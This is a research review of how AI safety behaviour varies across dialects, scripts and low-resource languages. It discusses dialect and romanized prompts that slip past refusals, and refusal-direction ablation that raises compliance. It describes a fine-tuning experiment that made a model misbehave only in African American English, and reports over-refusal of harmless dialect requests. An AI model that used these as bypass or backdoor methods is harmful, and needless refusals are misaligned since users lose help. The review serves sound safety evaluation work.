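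GPT-5.2 flagged only 60 of the 3,500 replies. Even if all 60 were among the 242 checked replies, the person must have labelled about 70 or more as unsafe, and GPT-5.2 must have missed at least 30 of them. The judge's average rate of 1.7% could therefore be far too low. The paper gives no details of how the team chose the replies to check. If the unflagged ones were a random sample, the true average would be about ten times higher, but the error would be smaller if the team deliberately chose doubtful replies.

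Zaghouani and colleagues are right to call their rates conservative, but "below 5%" offers little reassurance. They also give only one agreement figure for all varieties combined. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) proposes measuring a judge's agreement with people separately from its consistency across languages and across dialects. Both measurements are necessary because a judge could be perfectly consistent while missing the same third of unsafe replies in every dialect.

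### Harmless dialect flagged as harmful

Researchers have studied the opposite error for longer, mostly on social media. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets and found bias against AAE in all of them.

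The human labels were part of the cause. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in. A classifier trained on labels made without this information would learn the annotators' misreadings, and testing it against similar labels would not reveal them. People who check an automated judge therefore need to know the dialect.

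In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity classifier still wrongly flagged harmless AAE posts more often than standard English ones at every threshold. The median score for AAE posts was only about 0.05 out of 1, so most would pass an ordinary filter. The difference matters for posts with higher scores, especially if a platform sets a strict threshold.

*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested how moderation models treat reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. Llama Guard 3 flagged these uses at high rates for two of the three slurs tested and assigned friendly and hostile uses to much the same harm categories. Sabadin and colleagues cite a similar result from HateCheck, an English test in which four older systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs. The same systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Swearing is common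 in harmless training text and reclaimed slurs are much rarer, which suggests the systems lacked examples of how a particular community talks.

Unusual spelling could also cause false flags, even outside dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, controls for this well. The researchers added random typos to standard English prompts until a separate model rated them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. If a filter flags the dialect versions more often than the ones with typos, unusual spelling alone is unlikely to be the reason. The researchers designed similar tests for Egyptian Arabic and Bavarian.

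Most of this evidence is about posts rather than requests to a chat model. The closest chat example is Claude Fable 5's refusal to explain everyday Iraqi words, probably because of an added filter.

Counting only false positives can also mislead, because a filter that never flags anything has none. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on harmful messages and harmless ones that look similar. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system was reliably worse than a native speaker at telling them apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and romanized Hindi. They also found that a test reporting only false positives can make the language a system handles worst look like the one it treats most fairly.

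Raising a filter's threshold for a dialect is therefore a poor remedy on its own. It would block fewer harmless messages from the dialect's speakers but also let through more of the abuse aimed at them.

### Safeguards for Singlish

Singapore has some of the best-developed safeguards for a local variety. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench, a set of 1,341 Singlish texts with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The texts come from local web forums, forum comments rewritten as chatbot queries, and an automated search for texts that existing classifiers got wrong. Three language models labelled them by majority vote.

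In an example from Chua and colleagues, most of the classifiers treated talk of jumping onto the metro tracks as a serious risk of self-harm, although Singaporeans may say this to express frustration. The study's main results can't show how common such false positives are. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for the label "unsafe" on the Singlish texts. The LionGuard 2 score comes from Tan and colleagues, and the second row is calculated from the share of unsafe texts.

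| Classifier | F1 on Singlish |
|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 |
| Flagging every text | 86.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 |

Because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a filter that blocked everything would outscore every general classifier in the table. A low score here mostly reflects missed harm, and a classifier could score high while still blocking harmless Singlish.

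The benchmark also doesn't isolate the effect of dialect. Chua and colleagues compare WildGuard's average of 47.3% with the 86.1% it scored on standard English tests. It scored 78.9% on Singlish alone, and very low scores in Malay and Tamil pulled the average down. The English tests contained different texts, so even the remaining difference may not be due to Singlish. Testing a standard English version of each text would settle this. The automated search also makes the comparison less fair, because it targeted the weaknesses of five classifiers, including Amazon's. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) adds that forum posts mostly reflect how people talk to each other, not to a chatbot.

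LionGuard 2's lead is probably real but somewhat inflated. The same three language models labelled both its training data and RabakBench, so it may have learned their labelling patterns. On a separate set of newer comments, it scored 77.0%, against 57.1% for the best commercial or general classifier tested, but the same three models also labelled that set. A stronger check used 391 difficult cases that native speakers wrote or collected. On these, LionGuard 2 beat its nearest competitor by 2.4 points in Chinese and 8.3 in Malay, but it did less well in Tamil.

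### Local data, translation or several judges

The evidence for local training data is the strongest. Tan and colleagues trained the same small classifier on different data. Its average F1 was 80.3% with Singaporean comments alone, 45.3% with public English datasets alone, and 81.5% with both. Local data also helps larger models. Llama Guard 3 scored 55.2% on Singlish as released and 89.8% after the team trained it on local data. The data and time needed are modest, since LionGuard 2 used 26,207 texts and takes less than two minutes to retrain.

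Local data doesn't replace general data, though. *LionGuard* (2024), which introduced the first version of the classifier, lists examples that some classifiers missed and others caught. Only LionGuard caught an ethnic insult that used a local acronym, but it missed an insult to immigrants in ordinary English that two general classifiers caught.

It takes less work to translate dialect into a standard language and then use an existing classifier. None of these studies tested this on dialect, but the image-generator filters described earlier caught some mixed-language prompts only after translation into English. Translation may also change how harmful the text is. Tan and colleagues found that adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil to their training data lowered LionGuard 2's scores, and they suspect that the translations lost some of the toxicity. Translation models may also refuse to translate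 harmful text. Nor does translation necessarily prevent false flags, because a literal translation of the remark about metro tracks still sounds like a suicide threat.

Zaghouani and colleagues suggest using several judges. This can help when the judges are all fairly good and make different mistakes. If three independent judges each have a recall of 90%, a majority vote has a recall of 97%. For independent judges with recalls *a*, *b* and *c*, the vote's recall is

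*ab + ac + bc − 2abc*

Calculating the recall of a majority vote from the individual recalls of Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard gives about 26%, close to the 28.5% that Abdelnasser and colleagues found. The two judges with low recall outvoted the one with high recall. Flagging a reply when any judge flags it would avoid this but produce more false flags. No voting rule helps with harm that all the judges miss, which is a real danger if they were all trained on standard-language data.

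Choosing the judges before combining them works better. Chua and colleagues had six Singlish speakers and six language models label the same 50 texts. They left out one person at a time and checked whether each model agreed with the other five people at least as well as that person did. They kept the three best models, whose kappa with the human consensus ranged from 0.68 to 0.72. A tester could do the same for each dialect, but 50 texts per dialect would be too few to show whether a judge is equally accurate in two dialects.

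## Evidence from model internals and fine-tuning

A count of refusals can show that a model treats two varieties differently, but not why. To find the cause, researchers have examined the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt and the data it is trained on. Almost all of this work compares separate languages or measures something other than refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals of prompts written in dialect.

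### Four explanations and their predictions

Safety training may cover too few forms of a language. Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses web text that includes some dialect, slang and romanized writing. The examples that teach a model to refuse are far fewer, and most are in standard language. A model could therefore know a dialect well enough to answer a harmful request in it without having learned to refuse such a request.

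Unusual spelling is another possible cause. A model processes text in chunks called tokens, and an unusual spelling splits a familiar word into tokens that rarely appeared together in its training data.

Another possibility is that the model represents the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. Or it may infer from the dialect what kind of person is writing and adapt its answer to that person.

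| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Safety examples cover too few forms | Adding safety examples in the variety closes the gap |
| Unfamiliar tokens | The gap shrinks when the model reads both versions in equally small pieces |
| Harm registered, refusal not triggered | A researcher can detect the harm in the model's internal state, and strengthening the signal restores refusals |
| Inferred user | Stating the user's background in standard language has the same effect as the dialect |

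More than one of these can be true. Poor coverage in training could be the reason why a refusal isn't triggered.

### One word in two spellings

In an example from *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), a tokenizer, the program that splits text for a model, might keep "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. The tokenizer's vocabulary comes from a large text collection, so common spellings tend to stay whole.

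The difference in token count is small for most text in African American English (AAE). On tweets paired with standard English rewrites, seven tokenizers produced on average seven more tokens per hundred words for the AAE version. In a second collection, Indian and Singaporean English required fewer tokens than standard English, so not every dialect requires extra tokens.

Nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters had been less accurate on reasoning problems in AAE than on the same problems in standard English. Yang then split the problems into single characters, which should have narrowed the gap if the way the tokenizer split words had caused it. The gap widened for five models and narrowed for four, with no significant change overall.

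AAE also reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, more than random misspellings or translation into another language, which reduced it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. Unfamiliar strings of letters are therefore not the main problem. But the models had learned from ordinary tokens, and switching to characters at test time can't undo what they learned or failed to learn from them. The test also measured accuracy on harmless problems, not refusals.

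Tokenization could matter more for romanized writing, where every word changes, but nobody seems to have run the character test on Arabizi. Evidence from Urdu suggests that Latin letters can help. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) compared how stable models' labels were across forms of Urdu. Labels were most stable for romanized Urdu and for romanized Urdu mixed with English, though stable labels can still be wrong. The paper suggests that these forms share more tokens with English than Urdu script does. It used only one dataset for each form, and the mixed dataset was labelled for emotion instead of harm.

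### Different internal units for different scripts

A model can understand romanized text and still process it differently. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, gave four Llama and Gemma models the same sentences in their native scripts and in Latin letters. They listed the internal units, such as individual neurons, that responded selectively to each form, and then calculated

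*overlap = units on both lists / units on either list*

The overlap between native and romanized versions of a language was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between romanized text and English was near zero. The model processed romanized Hindi differently from both native-script Hindi and English. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed the lists much less than changing the script did. The separation persisted in the models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which translated romanized text fairly well, so poor comprehension can't fully explain it.

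Verma and colleagues suggest that script changes may affect safety by sending a request through different internal units. That would fit the earlier Arabizi result, in which refusals returned once models had decoded the text into ordinary writing. However, they did not test refusals, and their method looks only at units selective for particular languages. It leaves out units that respond to the same meaning in every language, and refusals might depend on those.

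### How to find a refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation. To find a refusal direction, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at a fixed position near the end of the prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

*r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts*

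The result might reflect only the topics of the two sets, so the next step is to test whether it controls refusals. Researchers scale *r* to length 1, call it *u*, and remove that component from every activation *x*:

*x′ = x − (x · u)u*

In two dimensions, if *x* is (3, 4) and the refusal direction *u* is (1, 0), then *x′* is (0, 4), because the part of *x* along *u* is removed and the rest stays the same. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on that direction. The opposite test is to add a multiple of *u* and see whether refusals increase.

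Representing refusal as a single direction in a model's activations is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for different categories of request that a model should decline. But one direction controls enough of the behaviour to be useful for comparing languages.

### Transfer from one language to another

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. They computed refusal directions from 128 prompts of each kind and tested them on 572 other harmful prompts. They measured compliance, counting any reply that a classifier did not label as a refusal.

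Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in the other languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked almost as well, with compliance near or above 90% in every language where the model had reliably refused. Adding the English direction reduced compliance. In Gemma 2 9B, compliance fell to zero in most languages, though in Yoruba it fell only from 58% to 28%.

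These models therefore seem to have one refusal mechanism that many languages share. Wang and colleagues argue that the models still refuse less in some languages because they separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. The researchers measure this separation with a silhouette score, which is near 1 for two tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German.

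The silhouette scores do not predict refusals well, though. Llama complied with 3.5% of harmful prompts in German but 82.9% in Yoruba, even though Yoruba had the higher score (0.32). Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to clusters that are compact but still poorly separated. If they are right, the silhouette score alone can't explain the gap in compliance between languages.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

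Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few resources for language technology. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen 2.5 14B. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts the model complied with. Each column is a prompt language, and each row shows which direction Ivanova removed.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
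|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was so high to begin with that it had little room to rise. Ivanova therefore calculates how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

*normalised effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)*

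For the English direction, this is 0.81 in Bashkir and 0.89 in Tajik, so the few refusals that remained in those languages depended mostly on the same mechanism as in English. The Bashkir direction has a negative effect on Bashkir itself, so it isn't a refusal direction. This is not surprising, because Qwen refused few Bashkir prompts, which left little refusal behaviour from which to compute one.

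Ivanova concludes that directions from the two languages with the highest compliance don't reliably affect refusals in any language. This is too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction is weaker than the English one, but removing it raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, far more than sampling error would explain.

The opposite test, adding the English direction, is more informative about the missing refusals. It lowered compliance from about 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from about 24% to 1% in Belarusian. Qwen can evidently refuse in all three languages when the refusal signal is strong enough. But adding the direction could also make Qwen refuse harmless requests, so the drop doesn't show that it had recognised the requests as harmful.

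The study tested one model with machine-translated prompts, which Ivanova checked using a knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than as a native speaker. Tajik and Farsi speakers can largely understand each other, but Tajik uses Cyrillic letters and Farsi uses Arabic ones. Also running the same prompts in Farsi, and in Tajik converted to Arabic letters, would help show how much of the Tajik gap comes from the script.

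### Harm that does not trigger a refusal

*Minionese* tested more directly whether models detect harm in prompts they fail to refuse. Ifebi and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was at least 0.85 for languages with a moderate amount of training text, such as Hindi and Turkish, even though the models often failed to refuse harmful prompts in those languages. For Yoruba and Zulu, it fell close to chance in the later layers.

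Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism is "intact but untriggered". In their account, the model encodes the harm, but this encoding has only a very small component along the refusal direction. In the languages with the least training text, the encoding itself breaks down.

The probe results are weaker evidence than they seem. Each harmless prompt was a copy of a harmful one with the harmful phrase replaced, so a probe could succeed by detecting words such as "violence" even if the model had not recognised the request as harmful. The team also found that the angle between the directions the probes used in English and in other languages ranged from 40 to 65 degrees for languages with plenty of training text, and was close to 90 for those with the least. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so an angle near 90 degrees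 may be only noise if the probe is guessing.

*Minionese* proposes that romanization destroys the harm signal early, while mixing languages disrupts the model's identification of the language. Both explanations are hypotheses, because the published probe scores and angles come only from ordinary translations. Ifebi and colleagues also note that they have not tested any of their internal explanations by intervening in the models.

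Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, did intervene in the model they studied, an Indian reasoning model called Sarvam 30B. They tested it in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Like Wang and colleagues, they computed the difference between the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts in each language, which they call a harm axis. In the middle layers, the English and Indian-language axes had a cosine similarity of 0.90, an angle of about 26 degrees, and the English axis was about one and a half times as long as the others. The model therefore distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in much the same way in all six languages, but more strongly in English.

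The change that accompanied an actual refusal came in later layers and was nearly at right angles to the harm axis. By the last layer, different languages also relied on different parts of the model. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks called experts. Of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English, each Indian language shared five to seven in the middle of the model but at most two in the last layer.

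Kompella and Mahajan then strengthened the harm signal at every step as Sarvam wrote its reply. The model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% interval 50% to 78%), but only 4% of harmless ones. Using a random direction of the same size instead produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. This is better evidence than Ivanova's result from adding a direction, because the low refusal rate on harmless requests shows that the model did not simply refuse everything.

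The result supports the idea that the model detects the harm but does not act on it, at least in Sarvam's case. It does not establish whether the same problem occurs with dialects. English and Tamil differ far more than two forms of Arabic do, and results from Sarvam in six languages don't show how it would respond to colloquial or romanized Hindi.

### Dialect inside the model

No published study seems to compute a refusal direction from dialect prompts and compare it with the standard one, but researchers have shown that models represent dialect clearly. Yang trained a simple classifier on the activations of nine models, and it could tell whether a problem was in AAE or standard English at least 99% of the time. Accuracy was still between 86% and 99.6% when the models read single characters.

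Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, changed the internal activations of Arabic models to make the models write in dialect. Adding a dialect direction to the activations worked even when the prompt was in Modern Standard Arabic. Changing individual neurons worked only for some dialects, and only when the prompt was already in dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses a similar direction to reduce models' preference for continuing African American English text in standard English.

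Both studies examine the form of a model's output, but their method could also test safety. A researcher could add the dialect direction while the model reads a prompt in the standard dialect. The prompt's tokens would stay the same, so any change in refusals would have to come from the model's internal representation of dialect.

A model needs a clear internal representation of dialect to infer from it who is writing, but having one doesn't show that the model makes this inference, because it also has to represent dialect to continue a text in the same style. Haq and Saldías's results count against the simplest version of the inferred-user explanation. Gemma refused much more often when a biography described the user as Black, but hardly more often when the instruction was in AAE. A whole message in AAE might have a stronger effect.

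### How much dialect survives pretraining filters

The coverage explanation assumes that models see more dialect in pretraining than in safety training. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open pretraining collections for AAE, which they call African American Language. A classifier identified it in only 0.007% of documents in RedPajama and 0.07% in C4, two widely used collections. The highest share was 0.18%, in a collection with relatively little filtering.

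Filters account for part of this. C4 excludes pages that contain any word on a block list. Deas and colleagues' counts imply that this list removed 37% of the documents identified as AAE but only about 8% of all documents. They also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to discard AAE than standard text.

Even these small shares probably overstate how much natural AAE the models are trained on. Three native speakers found features of AAE in less than half of the C4 documents they checked, because the classifier often flagged things like lists of rappers' names. They judged 51% of the C4 texts that did have such features unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements imitating the dialect.

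AAE makes up a small share of a very large pretraining collection, but that is still a lot of text, and models clearly learn some AAE from it. However, that text is a poor sample of how people speak. Poor pretraining coverage should also make a model worse at answering requests in AAE, which complicates the coverage explanation. Whether the model then gives more harmful answers depends on whether its ability to refuse harmful requests suffers more than its ability to answer them.

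Yang's results suggest one reason why safety training might not fully carry over to dialect. During training, each text updates the model's parameters in some direction. The updates from the AAE and standard versions of the same problem had a cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard problem had about the same effect as switching to AAE. So what a model learns from a standard text may transfer less well to a dialect version than their shared meaning suggests. However, the updates from the unrelated problems may have been similar partly because the problems shared a format, and none of the texts were safety examples.

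### How reward models score dialect

After pretraining, many developers train a chat model to give replies that people prefer, using a separate reward model to score the replies. If the reward model scores replies in dialect inaccurately, training could reinforce the wrong behaviour. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They then used fixed rules to translate the prompts and replies into AAE.

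Every reward model chose the better reply less often in AAE than in standard English. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant. In one case, a user asked where to have a sick dog put down. The reward model preferred a sympathetic, useful reply in standard English but a flat refusal in AAE. Training on such scores could teach a model to refuse too often when users write in dialect. Other errors were too permissive, favouring a reply that gave away private information.

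The translations may have caused some of these errors. In an earlier check, AAE speakers had rated part of the translation method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also compared reward models' scores for human-written AAE texts, mostly tweets, with their scores for standard English versions. Six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no clear difference. On the machine translations, all 17 had scored standard English higher.

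Yang found a similarly mixed pattern by giving ten reward models the same problem in each dialect with the same correct answer. Eight showed a significant preference for one dialect, but the direction varied with the type of problem and the effects were small. Such a preference may also do little harm in training methods that compare several replies to one prompt, because adding half a point to every reply to an AAE prompt leaves the differences between their scores unchanged. Errors in ranking the replies do affect training, so the drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is more worrying.

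A likely cause is that the reward models were trained on little AAE. Mire and colleagues found few AAE texts in the preference data that developers use to train such models. This is the closest available evidence that alignment data covers dialect poorly, but it doesn't show how much dialect the safety examples contain.

### Training a model to misbehave in one dialect

Fine-tuning experiments can show whether dialect can control a model's behaviour. In December 2025, a researcher published three small experiments of this kind on Qwen 2.5 14B. The test prompts were open questions, such as how to make money quickly with little effort, each written in both standard English and AAE. The model answered each version ten times, and GPT-4o scored how well the answers agreed with human values and safety.

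In the first experiment, the unmodified model scored almost the same in both dialects. However, the prompts did not test refusals, and there were too few of them to detect a small gap.

The second experiment used a version of Qwen that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, with questions in standard English. Such narrow training can cause emergent misalignment, where a model also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. On most of the test prompts, the bad behaviour was weaker in AAE. If bad behaviour learned in standard English spreads only partly to dialect, the same could be true of good behaviour, including refusals. The bad behaviour may also have been weaker in AAE because the prompts looked less like the training questions. Testing prompts with random misspellings would help to separate these possibilities.

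In the third experiment, the researcher trained Qwen on about 7,000 medical questions, half in AAE with bad answers and half in standard English with good ones. The model then scored considerably lower in AAE on every test prompt, including those unrelated to medicine. It also gave misaligned answers to some standard English prompts.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to change its behaviour in response to dialect, but not that ordinary training teaches it to. For that to happen, real training data would have to pair dialect with worse answers, and the experiment provides no evidence that it does. All three experiments used one model family and a handful of prompts. Their AAE text was written by a language model and may contain stronger or odder cues than a real speaker's message.

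Fine-tuning can also unintentionally change the gap between dialects. Fairness training by Kondapally and colleagues made Llama refuse far less overall, but the model went from refusing AAE prompts 1.1 times as often as standard English prompts to refusing them 1.9 times as often.

### Which explanations the evidence separates

Yang's character test makes token splitting an unlikely main cause of the accuracy gap between AAE and standard English. It does not show how much tokenization contributes to the much larger changes in refusals for Arabizi. Verma and colleagues found evidence that script affects processing well beyond the first step, but they did not connect this to safety.

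For separate languages, the best-supported explanation is that models detect harm but do not refuse, because strengthening the harm signal in Sarvam selectively restored refusals. This explanation identifies where the process fails, but not what in training caused it to fail. Poor safety coverage is a plausible cause, and it fits the earlier experiments in which safety examples reduced harmful replies in a particular style, although examples in formal Indonesian also protected the colloquial register.

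Refusals offer the least support for the explanation that models infer who the user is and respond accordingly. It is more plausible for judgements about speakers and for political positions, where changing only the dialect or script had large effects. Even in those cases, a model might be repeating associations from its training text without inferring anything about the user.

A researcher could test why a model refuses some requests in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) but answers them in Moroccan Arabic. After confirming that the model understands the Moroccan versions, the researcher could compare its internal harm signal in the two varieties. If the signal is equally strong in both, the failure occurs after harm detection. If it is weaker in Moroccan, the researcher could fine-tune one copy of the model on safety examples in Moroccan and another on the same examples in MSA. Only a larger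 improvement from the Moroccan examples would suggest that the model lacked safety training in the dialect, rather than safety training in general.

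## How an evaluation could sample language varieties

Asking whether a model is safe in Arabic can mean asking any of three questions, each of which needs a different sample of prompts. A company may want to know how often its model gives harmful answers across all the requests that Arabic speakers send. A regulator may care most about the variety in which the model does worst. A researcher may want to know how the model's behaviour changes when the same request is phrased in different varieties.

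### One model, three answers

Suppose people write harmful requests to a model in three forms of Arabic. The figures are invented.

| Form | Share of harmful requests | Unsafe response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) | 70% | 2% |
| Egyptian in Arabic letters | 25% | 3% |
| Moroccan in Latin letters | 5% | 12% |

The average risk weights each rate by its share of use:

*average risk = 0.70 × 2% + 0.25 × 3% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.75%*

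The worst-served variety has a rate of 12%. If the prompts are matched, the rate differs from that of MSA by 1 point for Egyptian and 10 points for Moroccan in Latin letters. The 2.75% figure alone does not show the result in the last row.

To estimate the average, a tester needs either a random sample of real requests, or separate rates for each form and good data on how common each form is among harmful requests. Weighting the rates by each form's share of all messages would give the wrong average if people who write casually in dialect ask for harmful things more or less often than people who write in MSA.

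A random sample is a poor way to find the worst-served variety. Out of 1,000 requests, only about 50 would be in Moroccan Arabic written in Latin letters. If six of those 50 received unsafe replies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. The tester needs many prompts in every variety, including the rare ones.

Picking out the worst-scoring variety after seeing the results tends to overstate its failure rate. If the true rate were 5% in all six varieties and the tester used 550 separate prompts for each, the highest measured rate would be about 6.2% on average, by chance alone. The tester can avoid this bias by using half of the prompts to pick the worst variety and the other half to estimate its rate.

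Measuring the shift requires paired prompts but no usage data at all.

### What is known about how people write to chatbots

Nobody can yet calculate the average risk for Arabic, because each variety's share of use is unknown. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users mainly use a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. It assigns each user the language in which they send the most messages, so someone who writes 60% of their messages in English and 40% in Arabizi would count as an English user. The figures also don't separate dialect from MSA or one script from another. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) breaks down use by age, topic and work, but not by language or script.

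Public chat logs such as WildChat are a good source of real phrasing. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes WildChat as a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, including some code-switching. Its users agreed to share their data in return for free access through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. According to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), 21.6% of them were in the United States, 15.6% in Russia and 10.0% in China. The share of Arabizi in the log is therefore not a reliable estimate of its share in messages typed on phones in Cairo.

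Surveys of Arabizi have asked about texting and social media, and Keleg and colleagues call for research on whether people also use it with language models. Habits differ by country. Ten of their Egyptian respondents had stopped using Arabizi, compared with at most one in each of the other four countries studied. A few respondents in Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia type Arabic only in Arabizi. Age may matter too, since an earlier study they cite found Arabizi widespread among Egyptians aged 17 to 23, while most of their own respondents were older.

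A study of how people write to a chatbot can itself influence how they write. For *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), students in Curaçao chatted with a bot about university life. The researchers told the bot to open in English, follow the language of the student's last message and use only one language per reply. A student who would mix three languages with a friend might not do so with a bot that never mixes them in a reply.

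The best usage data come from a health service in India. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 3,153 WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and carers had sent to a non-profit. Latin letters were used in 82% of the Hindi messages, 73% of the Telugu and 39% of the Marathi. The team chose the sample to cover every language and message length, so these shares may differ somewhat from those in the full set of about 133,000 conversations. Still, a test of Hindi only in its native script would miss the script used in most of these Hindi messages.

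Khullar and colleagues also tested how well models sorted the messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and those with too little information. For the stronger models, accuracy, measured by weighted F1 score, was 1 to 8 points lower on romanized messages. Averaged over four of these models, the most dangerous mistake, calling an emergency a non-emergency, was less common in romanized messages (15.3%) than in native script (21.2%). However, the four models labelled more emergencies as lacking information when the messages were romanized (19.4%) than when they were in native script (11.9%). The harm this causes depends on whether the service then asks a follow-up question.

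People who write in different scripts may also have different problems, so the team ran a matched test as well. GPT-4o translated 453 health prompts into each language in both scripts, and the average gap was 5.4 points. The real messages show what happens in use, and the matched prompts show that script contributes to it, though GPT-4o's romanization may not look like a real user's.

This study concerns medical triage, not refusals. No published study seems to take harmful requests from a deployed chatbot and compare the replies by dialect or script. Until one does, a tester can calculate the average under several assumed shares for each variety. In the invented example, raising Moroccan Arabic in Latin letters from 5% to 20% of requests, and lowering MSA's share by the same amount, raises the average from 2.75% to 4.25%.

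### A sampling frame for Arabic

A sampling frame lists every kind of prompt that a test could include. One for Arabic could start from the six varieties and eleven named harm categories in *SalamahBench*, and add two scripts (Arabic and Latin letters) and two registers (careful and casual). With 50 harmful prompts in each cell, and a harmless twin for each, the total is

*6 × 2 × 2 × 11 × 50 × 2 = 26,400 prompts*

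A harmless twin is a harmless request on the same subject and in the same form as a harmful prompt. If the harmful prompt asks how to run a scam, its twin might ask how to recognise one. Twins need a quota, or some cells end up empty. Zaghouani and colleagues' dataset, for example, has no harmless prompts about fraud, bullying or hate speech in any variety.

Some of the 24 combinations of variety, script and register hardly exist. When Keleg and colleagues collected romanized sentences, they left out those close to MSA, because MSA in Latin letters looks unnatural outside special cases such as a prayer quoted in a casual message. One team member writes Moroccan Arabic online in Latin letters and keeps Arabic script for MSA. Casual MSA is almost a contradiction, and careful dialect in Latin letters is probably rare. Dropping these leaves 16 forms: careful MSA in Arabic letters, and three forms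 of each dialect.

The tester can reduce the work further by testing only some combinations of variety, wording and script. For example, all six varieties could appear in careful wording and Arabic letters, while only two dialects, such as Lebanese and Moroccan, also appear in casual wording in both scripts.

| Design | Forms | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 24 | 26,400 |
| Without combinations that people rarely write | 16 | 17,600 |
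| Six varieties, with casual wording and Latin letters in two dialects | 10 | 11,000 |

The smallest design still isolates each factor. For Lebanese, the steps are:

| From | To | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | Careful Lebanese, Arabic letters | Dialect |
| Careful Lebanese, Arabic letters | Casual Lebanese, Arabic letters | Register |
| Casual Lebanese, Arabic letters | Casual Lebanese, Latin letters | Script |

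This design gives the tester no direct evidence about Syrian written in Latin letters. If the script effect is similar in Lebanese and Moroccan, the tester can reasonably expect a similar effect in Syrian. If the effect differs between the two, the tester has to add more dialects.

Code-switching fits badly into a grid like this. Hamed and colleagues note that research has concentrated on mixtures of dialect with MSA or a foreign language, which are also the common ones in real life, and that the most studied foreign mixtures are Egyptian with English and Algerian with French. Requiring the same amount of French in every dialect would produce prompts that nobody writes. The label "code-switched" can also cover very different texts. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of a health chatbot, distinguishes romanized Urdu containing one English word (*yeh kaam easy hai*) from a message with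 one sentence in English and the next in romanized Urdu. I would let prompt writers mix languages as they normally do and measure the mixing afterwards.

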